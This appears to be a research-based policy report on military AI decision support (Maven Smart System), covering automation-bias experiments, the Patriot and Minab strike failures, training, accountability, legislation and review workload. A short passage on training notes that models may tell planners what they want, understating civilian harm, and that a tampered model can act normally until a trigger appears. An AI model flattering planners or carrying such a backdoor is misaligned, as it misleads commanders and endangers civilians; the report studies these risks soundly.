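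Reliance can be reasonable, as it is with satellite navigation. Armed forces use it to move troops, guide weapons and keep time, and few people think they should have refused it. They have also kept other methods, such as maps and inertial navigation, which works out a vehicle's position from its movement. These methods are less convenient, but they work when an enemy jams the satellite signal.

The comparison with GPS is limited, partly because the US government owns and operates GPS but gets MSS from one company. A GPS receiver gives a position and a time, which a soldier can often check against a map. MSS combines many kinds of work, and its users would find a ranked list of targets much harder to check. The example of satellite navigation therefore supports adopting a useful system but is weak support for abandoning the alternatives.

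The modernisers are right that the old arrangements were bad. GAO, which audits for Congress, found in *Defense Command and Control* that officials knew too little about the lessons of each other's experiments, which could lead to duplicated work. A shared platform could help with that. But GAO also found that overly restrictive classification was a major obstacle to sharing data, and the officials it interviewed knew of nobody working on a solution. Software cannot change classification rules, so some of the old problems may remain after the switch to MSS.

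It is also uncertain how much MSS has improved results so far. Vincent's sources cautioned in August 2026 that the department had disclosed very little evidence that the system was moving beyond scattered deployments. A Pentagon official did not say whether every combatant command could use the latest tools through MSS. Transportation Command had earlier described MSS as one of several tools it uses. These accounts suggest that reliance varies widely between commands and that some could lose MSS without much trouble.

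But a system can be hard to give up even when its results are disappointing. If a command has kept its older tools alongside MSS, the staff can go back to them, but if those tools are gone, the staff will need MSS whether or not it works well. A command could test how much it depends on MSS by running an exercise with the system switched off and measuring how much its staff still got done. No results from such an exercise appear to be public.

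## How does the system change operators' judgement and skill?

An exercise with MSS switched off would not test how well staff judge its recommendations in normal use, when they may still accept a wrong one or reject a right one.

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's sound advice in favour of their own weaker judgement. People with calibrated trust rely on a system only as far as its accuracy at the task warrants. In 2022, an analyst with calibrated trust might have accepted most of Maven's labels for vehicles in a Middle Eastern desert, but checked every label for a Russian tank in snow.

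An approval rate alone is not enough to judge whether an operator's trust in the system is calibrated. Suppose an officer approves 99 of 100 recommendations. If the one he rejected was the only wrong one, he judged all 100 correctly. If ten were wrong and he had the evidence to notice, he approved at least nine that he should have rejected.

### Why people stop checking

Time pressure can make it impossible to check everything. If a proper check took five minutes, a 20-person cell doing nothing else could check at most 240 of the 1,000 decisions an hour that Army leaders hoped for. Speed may also make checking seem unnecessary. *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, a commentary from West Point's Modern War Institute, describes "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders assume that the machine has already vetted information that arrives quickly.

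A heavy workload can have the same effect without a deadline, because every check takes attention from another task. But Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that time limits, difficulty, workload and stress can either strengthen or weaken automation bias.

People check a system less when it has a good record, even though that record is the best reason to trust it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

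A more accurate system can be the better choice even if its operator stops checking for errors. Suppose a system mislabels 100 of every 1,000 objects and a wary operator catches 80 of these errors, so 20 get through. Engineers then reduce the errors to ten per 1,000, and the operator, who now rarely finds anything wrong, stops checking. Only ten errors get through, half as many as before. But if the force moves to a new region where the system again makes 100 errors per 1,000, and the operator still isn't checking, all 100 get through.

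### An experiment with civilians

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised on five pictures. In each of ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it.

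The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They also said it either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested. The advice was randomly right or wrong, regardless of which description the participant read.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, a harder round raised this rate by about 3.5 percentage points and a description of extensive testing raised it by about 1.7 points. Both effects are small. The harder rounds gave participants both less time and a more obscured picture, so the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure. Participants also only read about the testing, which is different from working with a system for months and seeing it succeed.

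Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into one score. They estimated that people with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing an answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with moderate scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

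These rates measure how easily advice sways people, which is not quite the same as automation bias, because someone who changes a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The study has some evidence on how well people used the advice. Among those who had done poorly in practice, accuracy in using it rose with AI background, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

### Cadets and soldiers

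Horowitz and Kahn argued that civilians were a reasonable substitute for military personnel in this experiment. Fairly junior personnel would do such a task, and the researchers saw no reason to expect the public to do it differently.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues checked this by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

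| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, share of the same easier rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Changed answer, adviser described as extensively tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
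| Changed answer, adviser described as still being tested | 11.4% | 4.6% |

When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed its advice in an estimated 8.3 per cent of rounds, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians. These estimates are the more useful ones for judging risk because they exclude rounds in which the AI was right. They also adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

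Both groups appear to have rejected sound advice far more often than they followed bad advice, but the rejection rates of around 45 per cent are probably much too high. With five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice. The study's total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet whose first answer was right, and who kept it when the AI agreed, would then be counted as rejecting sound advice. The researchers acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

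Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, though they say they cannot prove it. Other explanations are possible. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The civilians also came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. The adjustments may not remove all of these differences.

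The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the civilians barely responded to this description. The researchers see this as a sign of calibrated trust, but the description was unrelated to the adviser's real accuracy in the experiment. It was sensible for the cadets to consider it, but the same habit could mislead them if a supplier exaggerated how well it had tested a new model.

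An Australian experiment found no effect of AI advice in either direction. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, asked 81 trainee officers to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached carrying an object such as a rifle or a camera. The trainees had to decide whether to shoot, under rules that required them to identify hostile intent. Some clips had labels of the kind an object-recognition system produces, which were correct in some clips and incorrect in others, and the remaining clips had no labels.

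The labels made no detectable difference to the trainees' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think this was because the trainees were confident enough in what they could see for themselves. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The trainees could also check the AI by looking at the object. A staff officer who receives a target ranked from satellite images, intercepted signals and old reports often has no such simple check.

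Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky came closer to the work of a targeting headquarters in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for which they built a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026). The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions.

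In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study in which he and his colleagues found no automation bias. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky calls the work "a single study with clear limitations".

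A lower approval rate for the AI's recommendations is a mistake only if its information was as reliable as the officers'. Hesitating to bomb a place full of civilians on a machine's recommendation may be good judgement. The researchers report that the more detailed explanations made people evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully, but detail can also reassure people without helping them find errors. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

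Senior officers also say they do not trust AI unconditionally. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. They trusted it more when it had a non-lethal purpose, some human control and international oversight. These are stated attitudes, and the officers might behave differently when reviewing a list of targets under a deadline.

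### From experiments to a headquarters

The West Point results suggest that error rates from civilian samples do not carry over to military personnel. On this task, the civilian figures would have overestimated how often cadets follow bad advice and would not have shown how cadets respond to information about testing. Cadets may also be a poor guide to experienced analysts. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers.

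The West Point experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants always gave an answer before receiving any advice. In a headquarters, the system may determine which objects a person looks at. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander can see several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the recommended one. If the software has removed the better option from the list, even a careful commander may have no reason to suspect a mistake.

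Summaries written by language models are harder to check. The aircraft task and the Australian videos used short identifications, each of which was right or wrong, but a language model may write a page that is mostly accurate and still leaves out one report or describes an attack that never happened. A reader would have to go back to the original documents to find the error, losing some of the time the summary was meant to save.

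Orders, like automation bias, can lead officers to approve doubtful targets. Early press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that helped select targets in Gaza, suggested that officers had only seconds to review each target. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, officers could have followed every instruction correctly and still approved many doubtful targets. Training them to be more sceptical would help little unless commanders also raised that level.

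### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shows how an organisation can encourage its operators to trust a machine too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In a third friendly-fire incident, allied forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site.

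In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, and a person orders the launch. In automatic mode, the software fires unless a person stops it. Kahn and colleagues (2024) report that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile.

Patriot crews trained with rote drills and got little practice in difficult judgements. The system also had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. Crews learned to favour "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. Breaking Defense reports that John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a badly trained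 crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

Conditions in the air had also changed. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives figures from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. In the first 30 days, Patriot units faced nine ballistic missile attacks they might have had to counter, while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate would have produced many false alarms. Suppose the system detected all nine attacks but mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. It would have given 41 false alarms, so about 82 per cent of its alarms would have been wrong. At one mistake in 10,000 flights, nearly a third would still have been wrong. These error rates are invented, but they show why a crew could not judge whether an alarm was real only from how reliably the system detected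 missiles.

The Defense Science Board's 2005 review found a chain of human and machine failures, and criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding puts more weight on how the military buys and develops software. He describes another Patriot failure, in which the system tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted crews would run the system for so long without restarting it.

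These explanations are compatible. Poor software made Patriot more likely to misidentify an aircraft, and the crews' training made them less likely to notice. But they lead to different remedies, because more sceptical crews would not repair the tracking fault, and better software would still leave crews unprepared for its remaining errors.

Telling people to take control may also not be enough. According to Breaking Defense, the F-18 was shot down after the Army had introduced safety measures meant to put humans firmly in charge.

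An earlier US Navy disaster involved a system that gave people a larger role. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the airliner as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

The crew of the USS Vincennes may never have taken in the correct information from their system, although some researchers cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that the crew rejected the system's output, while the 2024 study says they apparently failed to recognise it. If they overlooked it under stress, a clearer display might have helped more than greater trust in the machine.

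Unlike both systems, MSS mostly supports decisions that take longer than intercepting a missile, so its users may have time to consult other people and sources. That time shrinks as commanders demand more decisions per hour.

### Losing the skill to work without it

Skill decay is a separate problem from automation bias. An analyst might judge MSS output very well yet gradually lose the ability to build a target list by hand, and the loss might go unnoticed until the system failed.

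The West Point and Australian experiments could not detect such a loss because they covered only decisions made in a single short session (a median of 12 minutes in the West Point survey). To measure skill decay, researchers would have to test people's unaided work before they began using a system and again months or years later. They would also need a comparison group that kept working manually, because otherwise a fall in scores could mean that the later test was harder.

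Experience in aviation suggests that automation can erode operators' skills, though this is weaker evidence than such a test would provide. Kahn and colleagues (2024) discuss the crash of Air France flight 447, an Airbus whose autopilot shut off after the aircraft received inconsistent speed readings. The pilots then stalled the plane. The crash raised concern that Airbus's highly protective automation had eroded pilots' flying skills. Automation makes flying safer, but it also gives pilots fewer chances to practise taking over in difficult conditions, when pilots are most needed.

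The pilots of flight 447 also faced so many alerts that they had great difficulty understanding what was happening. Better-practised pilots might have made the same mistakes, and one accident cannot show how much of the crew's response came from lost skill rather than a confusing cockpit.

Targeting staff could face a similar problem if MSS handled the routine cases and left them the difficult ones. Routine work teaches people what normal activity looks like and how reliable different sources are. Without it, staff might have less experience to draw on in unusual cases. This is an inference from how people learn, and a force would need to test its own analysts to find out how fast this knowledge fades.

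Some philosophers also worry that operators will lose ethical judgement. Dobos and colleagues describe Shannon Vallor's idea of "moral deskilling", in which people who leave hard choices to machines gradually lose the ability to make them, because noticing and weighing what matters ethically is a skill that requires practice. The Australian trainees' decisions showed no sign that they had handed their judgement to the AI, but twelve short clips are a poor test of a change that might take years.

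An organisation can also lose a skill through staff turnover, even if nobody forgets it. If a third of the staff leaves each year and newcomers learn only MSS, about 30 per cent of the people who knew the manual method will remain after three years. The newcomers would need a full course in the manual method, rather than a refresher, before they could take over.

### When the model changes

Replacing a model can cause a different problem, because operators' experience with the old one may mislead them. When the Pentagon decided to remove Claude, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who co-wrote several of the studies above, raised this concern in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* She said she worried about "a slightly heightened risk of automation bias" in the early stages.

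She reasons that each model fails in its own ways, and that people who use one for months learn which requests it handles badly and which answers need a second look. When the model is replaced, they may keep checking for the old model's errors while the new one makes different ones. The people most at risk are those who know the old model best and have built the most customised workflows around it.

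This could happen even if the new model were more accurate. In another invented example, the old model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers and its users catch 80, so 20 get through. The new model makes only 60 errors in as many answers, but they are of unfamiliar kinds and users catch only 15, so 45 get through. As users learn the new model's weaknesses, they may catch more of its errors and benefit from its greater accuracy. The size of the risk would depend on how much the two models' errors overlap.

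Not all of these users would be showing automation bias. Some would be checking carefully, but for the wrong things. Others might trust the new model too much because the old one had served them well. In their 2024 study, Kahn and colleagues cite research supporting the second possibility, which found that drivers who first used a more capable automated system tended to carry their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. The finding concerns cars, and it does not show whether people also carry over their habits of looking for particular errors.

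A change of model might instead make people more suspicious. The West Point cadets took less advice from an adviser that was still being tested, and users who had lost a familiar tool might treat its replacement the same way. They could then reject good answers and spend more time checking than before. Which reaction is more common may depend on how their superiors introduce the new model.

Kahn offered her argument as a worry, not a measured result. An armed force could test it during a planned change of model by inserting known errors into practice material from both the old and new models. It could then compare the number of errors caught each week by experienced users, new users and people who had never used the old model. If Kahn is right, experienced users should at first miss more of the new model's errors than their results with the old one would predict, and the difference should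 shrink with practice. If they also reject more correct answers, the change has damaged their trust in good advice.

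## What are operators taught, and who checks their work?

Operators who don't learn about a system's weaknesses in training may discover them on the job. The US Army was still writing its standard course for MSS operators when the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. A US strike that day destroyed a school. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation say some staff at Central Command had expected MSS to flag out-of-date intelligence.

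### The courses

The Army's Combined Arms Command at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, started by training instructors. Stenson reports that their lessons ran from 23 to 27 February, ending the day before the war began. Senior instructors then had to develop an eight-hour, hands-on course for soldiers who operate MSS, and they were still working on it on 10 March. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said that MSS was reaching units so fast that "we need to deliver training as quickly as possible".

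Operators had some training in MSS, but without a standard course, what they knew probably depended on who had taught them. Central Command had used the system for years, and a captain at the National Guard Bureau was already teaching it to colleagues.

Officers will also study MSS at the Army's staff colleges. The Command and General Staff College plans to put it in the core curriculum for mid-career officers. Two more advanced schools will teach it, including one that prepares officers for command. Those future commanders will decide how much checking to expect from their staff, so they need to know the system's limits even if they never operate it.

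The Pentagon's AI office teaches people to build AI tools as well as use them. In July 2026 its GenAI.mil task force trained Pacific Fleet sailors in Hawaii to make AI agents, as a photograph published by Vincent shows. Builders need to be more careful than ordinary users, because if a builder gives an agent a bad instruction, everyone who uses the agent may get the same wrong answer.

Stenson describes the eight-hour course as practical instruction to help commanders make better-informed decisions faster. She does not mention lessons on how the system fails, on checking its output against original sources, or on working without it. The lesson plans may cover these topics, but the Army does not appear to have published them.

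*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that operators, commanders and technical staff should all learn the known ways these systems fail. An enemy might feed the system false sensor data. A model might give planners the answers they want, for example by understating the civilian harm from a strike. It might also learn to favour targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments with advanced models, but nobody has published figures on how often they occur in military use.

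Training cannot prepare operators for every failure. Someone who tampers with a model can make it behave normally until a particular trigger appears. An operator could not notice the tampering in daily work, so testers and security specialists have to look for it. Operators are better placed to catch ordinary errors, such as a wrong date or a label that does not match the picture.

An exercise could teach operators to check the evidence on a target. Instructors might give trainees a target file with an old military label and a recent satellite image that shows a playground, then count how many open the image before they approve the target. Several such cases would fit into eight hours, though they would leave less time for learning the software's functions.

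### The school in Minab

Something very similar happened on the first day of the war, when two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but has not released its report. Officials involved described the findings to Bloomberg, whose article the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon's investigation appears to be the only official inquiry into a strike in the Iran war publicly known to have examined an AI system's role.

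The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images suggest that a wall separated it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. A US analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The site entered Maven under that label and became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

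The officials said some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in MSS. They expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

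This differs from the automation bias that researchers measured in cadets and civilians, who could see the aircraft for themselves. The staff at Central Command may have seen no contrary evidence. They seem to have trusted the software to perform a check that it didn't, and one sentence in a training course could have corrected them.

The correction might not have saved the school. Someone would still have had to find the analyst's note or look closely at a recent image, and there was little time for either. The officials said the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, had shortened the time for finalising targets. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran they used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes.

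Nothing published so far shows that an AI system decided to attack the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out. The wrong label came from a database that people maintained, and it could also have misled staff working by hand. MSS may have made the error more dangerous by moving the target through the process faster and leading some people to think a machine had already checked it. The evidence for this comes mostly from unnamed officials who spoke to one news organisation. Only the full report could show how many people held this mistaken belief and whether it affected this target.

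After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders cannot judge how well it works without knowing how many it missed. Operators now have more reason to expect warnings from MSS, so they also need to learn which errors the function does not catch. Otherwise they may stop looking for stale records themselves.

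United Nations investigators, who examined the strike separately, concluded in September that the United States had not met its obligation to take every possible step to confirm that the school was a military target. That obligation is the same whether a person or a program proposed the target. The investigators also found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another on the same day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd, were war crimes. Their report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes.

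Advisers to Hegseth wanted to hold the Pentagon's own report until after the midterm elections in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since the vote. The House of Representatives' defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days would not begin until the Pentagon declared the report complete. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon still described it as ongoing.

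### Who is responsible for a strike?

The commander who approves a strike is responsible for it. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". Military lawyers advise the commander on whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Their advice depends on the information they receive, so a lawyer who saw the Minab site described as a Revolutionary Guard facility might well have had no objection.

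Civilian-harm specialists are more likely to look beyond the target file. They map the civilian surroundings, estimate how many non-combatants are present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. The Biden administration built up these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Hegseth later cut several of these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in total, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

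No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the specialists out of planning, according to the Bloomberg article in the Los Angeles Times. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were not mandatory. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

The *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) has since announced a revision of U.S. Air Force targeting doctrine that adds requirements for reducing civilian harm. Unless the Pentagon restores some of the lost posts, planners will have to meet these requirements with fewer specialists to help them.

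The Chief Digital and AI Office is responsible for the system itself. Before Feinberg's reorganisation in 2026, it shared this work with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. CSIS reports that the AI office paid for the licences and managed the text functions, while the agency produced vision models. According to Vincent, the official biography of Colonel Solsbury, the program director, describes her job as helping to expand and integrate the platform across the joint force. An office with that goal may be slow to publicise problems that would delay expansion, which is a good reason to have outsiders do some of the testing.

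Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. This would make it easier to find out who approved a bad target, but it would not give that person more time or a more accurate database.

### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that it does not extend to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander. A program that ranks 1,000 targets for human approval therefore does not have to meet the directive's requirements for testing and review, which apply to a missile that can choose its own target.

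The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it points out possible targets but leaves the choice to its operator. Similar software could therefore fall under the directive when it is part of a warship's weapon but not when a headquarters uses it, even to select far more targets.

Decision-support software still has to operate within other rules, and several new ones are in preparation.

| Rule | Does it cover decision support? | Position in late 2026 |
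|---|---|---|
| Law of war and rules of engagement | Yes, for every strike | In force |
| Directive 3000.09 | No, only functions in weapon systems | Revision due in early September |
| Presidential memorandum on AI | Yes, through testing methods for national-security AI | Methods due in early October |
| House defence policy bill | Yes, including planning and target development | Under negotiation |
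| Senate defence policy bill | Partly, through a rule on planning attacks | Under negotiation |

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon in June to update the directive by September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting Americans' civil liberties and privacy when they use AI, but that passage does not cover mistaken strikes abroad.

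The House bill would make a larger change by having the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that supports or materially influences decisions on the use of force, including the choice of targets and weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, who called this a "big change". Clark argued that in traditional planning, many people with different expertise check each other, while it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reaches its advice.

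Minab partly answers Clark, because several of the failures there were human. Analysts had noticed the changes at the site, but the organisation did not act on what they knew. AI guidelines would help only if they also covered the records the software uses.

The Senate bill would forbid the armed forces to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, and the bill does not explain what it would require in practice. A commander could claim to meet the standard after studying a file for an hour or just glancing at it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a letter from an advocacy group to the armed services committees, proposes a firmer rule that a person must approve each target and have enough time and information to exercise real judgement.

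The letter also objects that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version and later ran the aircraft-identification experiments with Kahn, is less worried about a revision because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. But he thinks it would be useful for Congress to put the central role of human decisions into law.

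A law would be harder to weaken than a directive, but also harder to correct. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said an AI policy may be outdated after six months. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but expects it to be difficult to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. Congress could reduce this problem by writing the duty to verify targets into law and leaving the technical tests to the Pentagon.

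Negotiators were still working on a final bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and will take over the committees in January 2027. If the negotiators drop the targeting provisions, the new leaders could try again the following year, but without Don Bacon, the retiring Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation.

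Other countries have gaps too. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, has published five draft procedures for units that use AI in targeting, because formal doctrine does not yet include any.

### Testing

Testers should find a system's faults before operators encounter them. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts at the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether major military systems work in realistic conditions. His memo allowed it 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff of 94. No public assessment shows how the cuts affected tests of MSS, but with fewer people the office must examine fewer systems, examine them less thoroughly or take longer.

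Two policies have also created more testing work. The defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 established a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon and two intelligence leaders 120 days to develop common methods for testing AI in national security. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains that the White House will review these methods before any publication, so outsiders may be unable to read them even once they exist.

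Rosen and Anderson-Samways urge the Pentagon to pay for more tests before the standard framework is ready. The armed forces are already using these systems in a war, so waiting for a perfect method would leave the systems untested during the most important period.

A test of the model alone could also miss the most serious problem. If MSS's vision model had correctly recognised every vehicle and building in 10,000 labelled pictures, testers would not have learned whether the intelligence database still listed a school as a military site. To find that error, they would have needed to follow complete target files through the system and compare them with recent evidence from outside it.

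CSET's *Beyond Targeting* recommends that the AI office fund data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands. These teams could see the local data and how staff actually use it. CSET's model is the 18th Airborne Corps, where operators worked alongside software engineers. This arrangement makes quick repairs easier, but testers who serve the command that wants a system may find it hard to recommend stopping it. Local teams would therefore work best alongside an independent office that can check their results.

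### Reviewing 342 targets a day

Harper reports Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 342 a day. Nobody has published the real review times, but if a thorough review of each target took 30 minutes, a day's reviews would take 171 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The first day's 1,000 targets would have needed more than 60 people.

Central Command had ten civilian-harm specialists before the staffing cuts. If they had divided the first day's targets among themselves and each worked 12 hours, they would have had about seven minutes per target. The one specialist left after the cuts would have had 43 seconds. The staff could have prepared many of these targets before the war and reviewed several buildings on one base together. Even so, one person could not have examined the whole list carefully in a few days.

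The next illustration shows what happens when review is imperfect. Suppose a staff reviewed 13,000 AI recommendations over the 38 days and 5 per cent of them, or 650, were wrong. The error rate and the catch rates are invented.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors caught | Errors missed | Missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 520 | 130 | about 3 |
| 50% | 325 | 325 | about 9 |

The number of AI recommendations could be higher or lower than the 13,000 targets struck, because people may have chosen many targets without AI and rejected many recommendations. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson says that MSS could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. The higher figure is nearly 15 times the average number of strikes a day. If staff reviewed that many targets, their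 workload would be far heavier than in the illustration, but Manson's claim is about the system's capacity and doesn't show how many targets people examined.

A missed error would not always kill civilians, because the missiles might hit an empty depot or a decoy. The illustration also leaves out cases where reviewers reject a correct recommendation by mistake, which could let a real threat escape.

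A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one missed. If the first caught 80 per cent of the errors and the second caught 80 per cent of the rest, only 26 of the 650 would get through. At Minab, two people who consulted the main intelligence database would both have seen the site listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The second person would have needed a different source, such as a new satellite image, to have much chance of noticing the school.

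Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting process. This would be safer, but at 342 targets a day it would require a large staff or slow the campaign. A force could reduce this extra work by requiring fresh evidence whenever the intelligence on a site was more than a few years old. The site at Minab would have met that condition, since it was classified as military before the school's walls were built.

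### Lavender

The best-known claims about hurried review concern the Israeli system Lavender. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

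The officers also said the army had sampled Lavender's results and knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Checking a target's sex would catch few of these errors, because a man wrongly marked as a militant would pass the check.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and her colleagues, who doubt the early press reports, are outside researchers, and no official inquiry appears to have published evidence that would settle the dispute.

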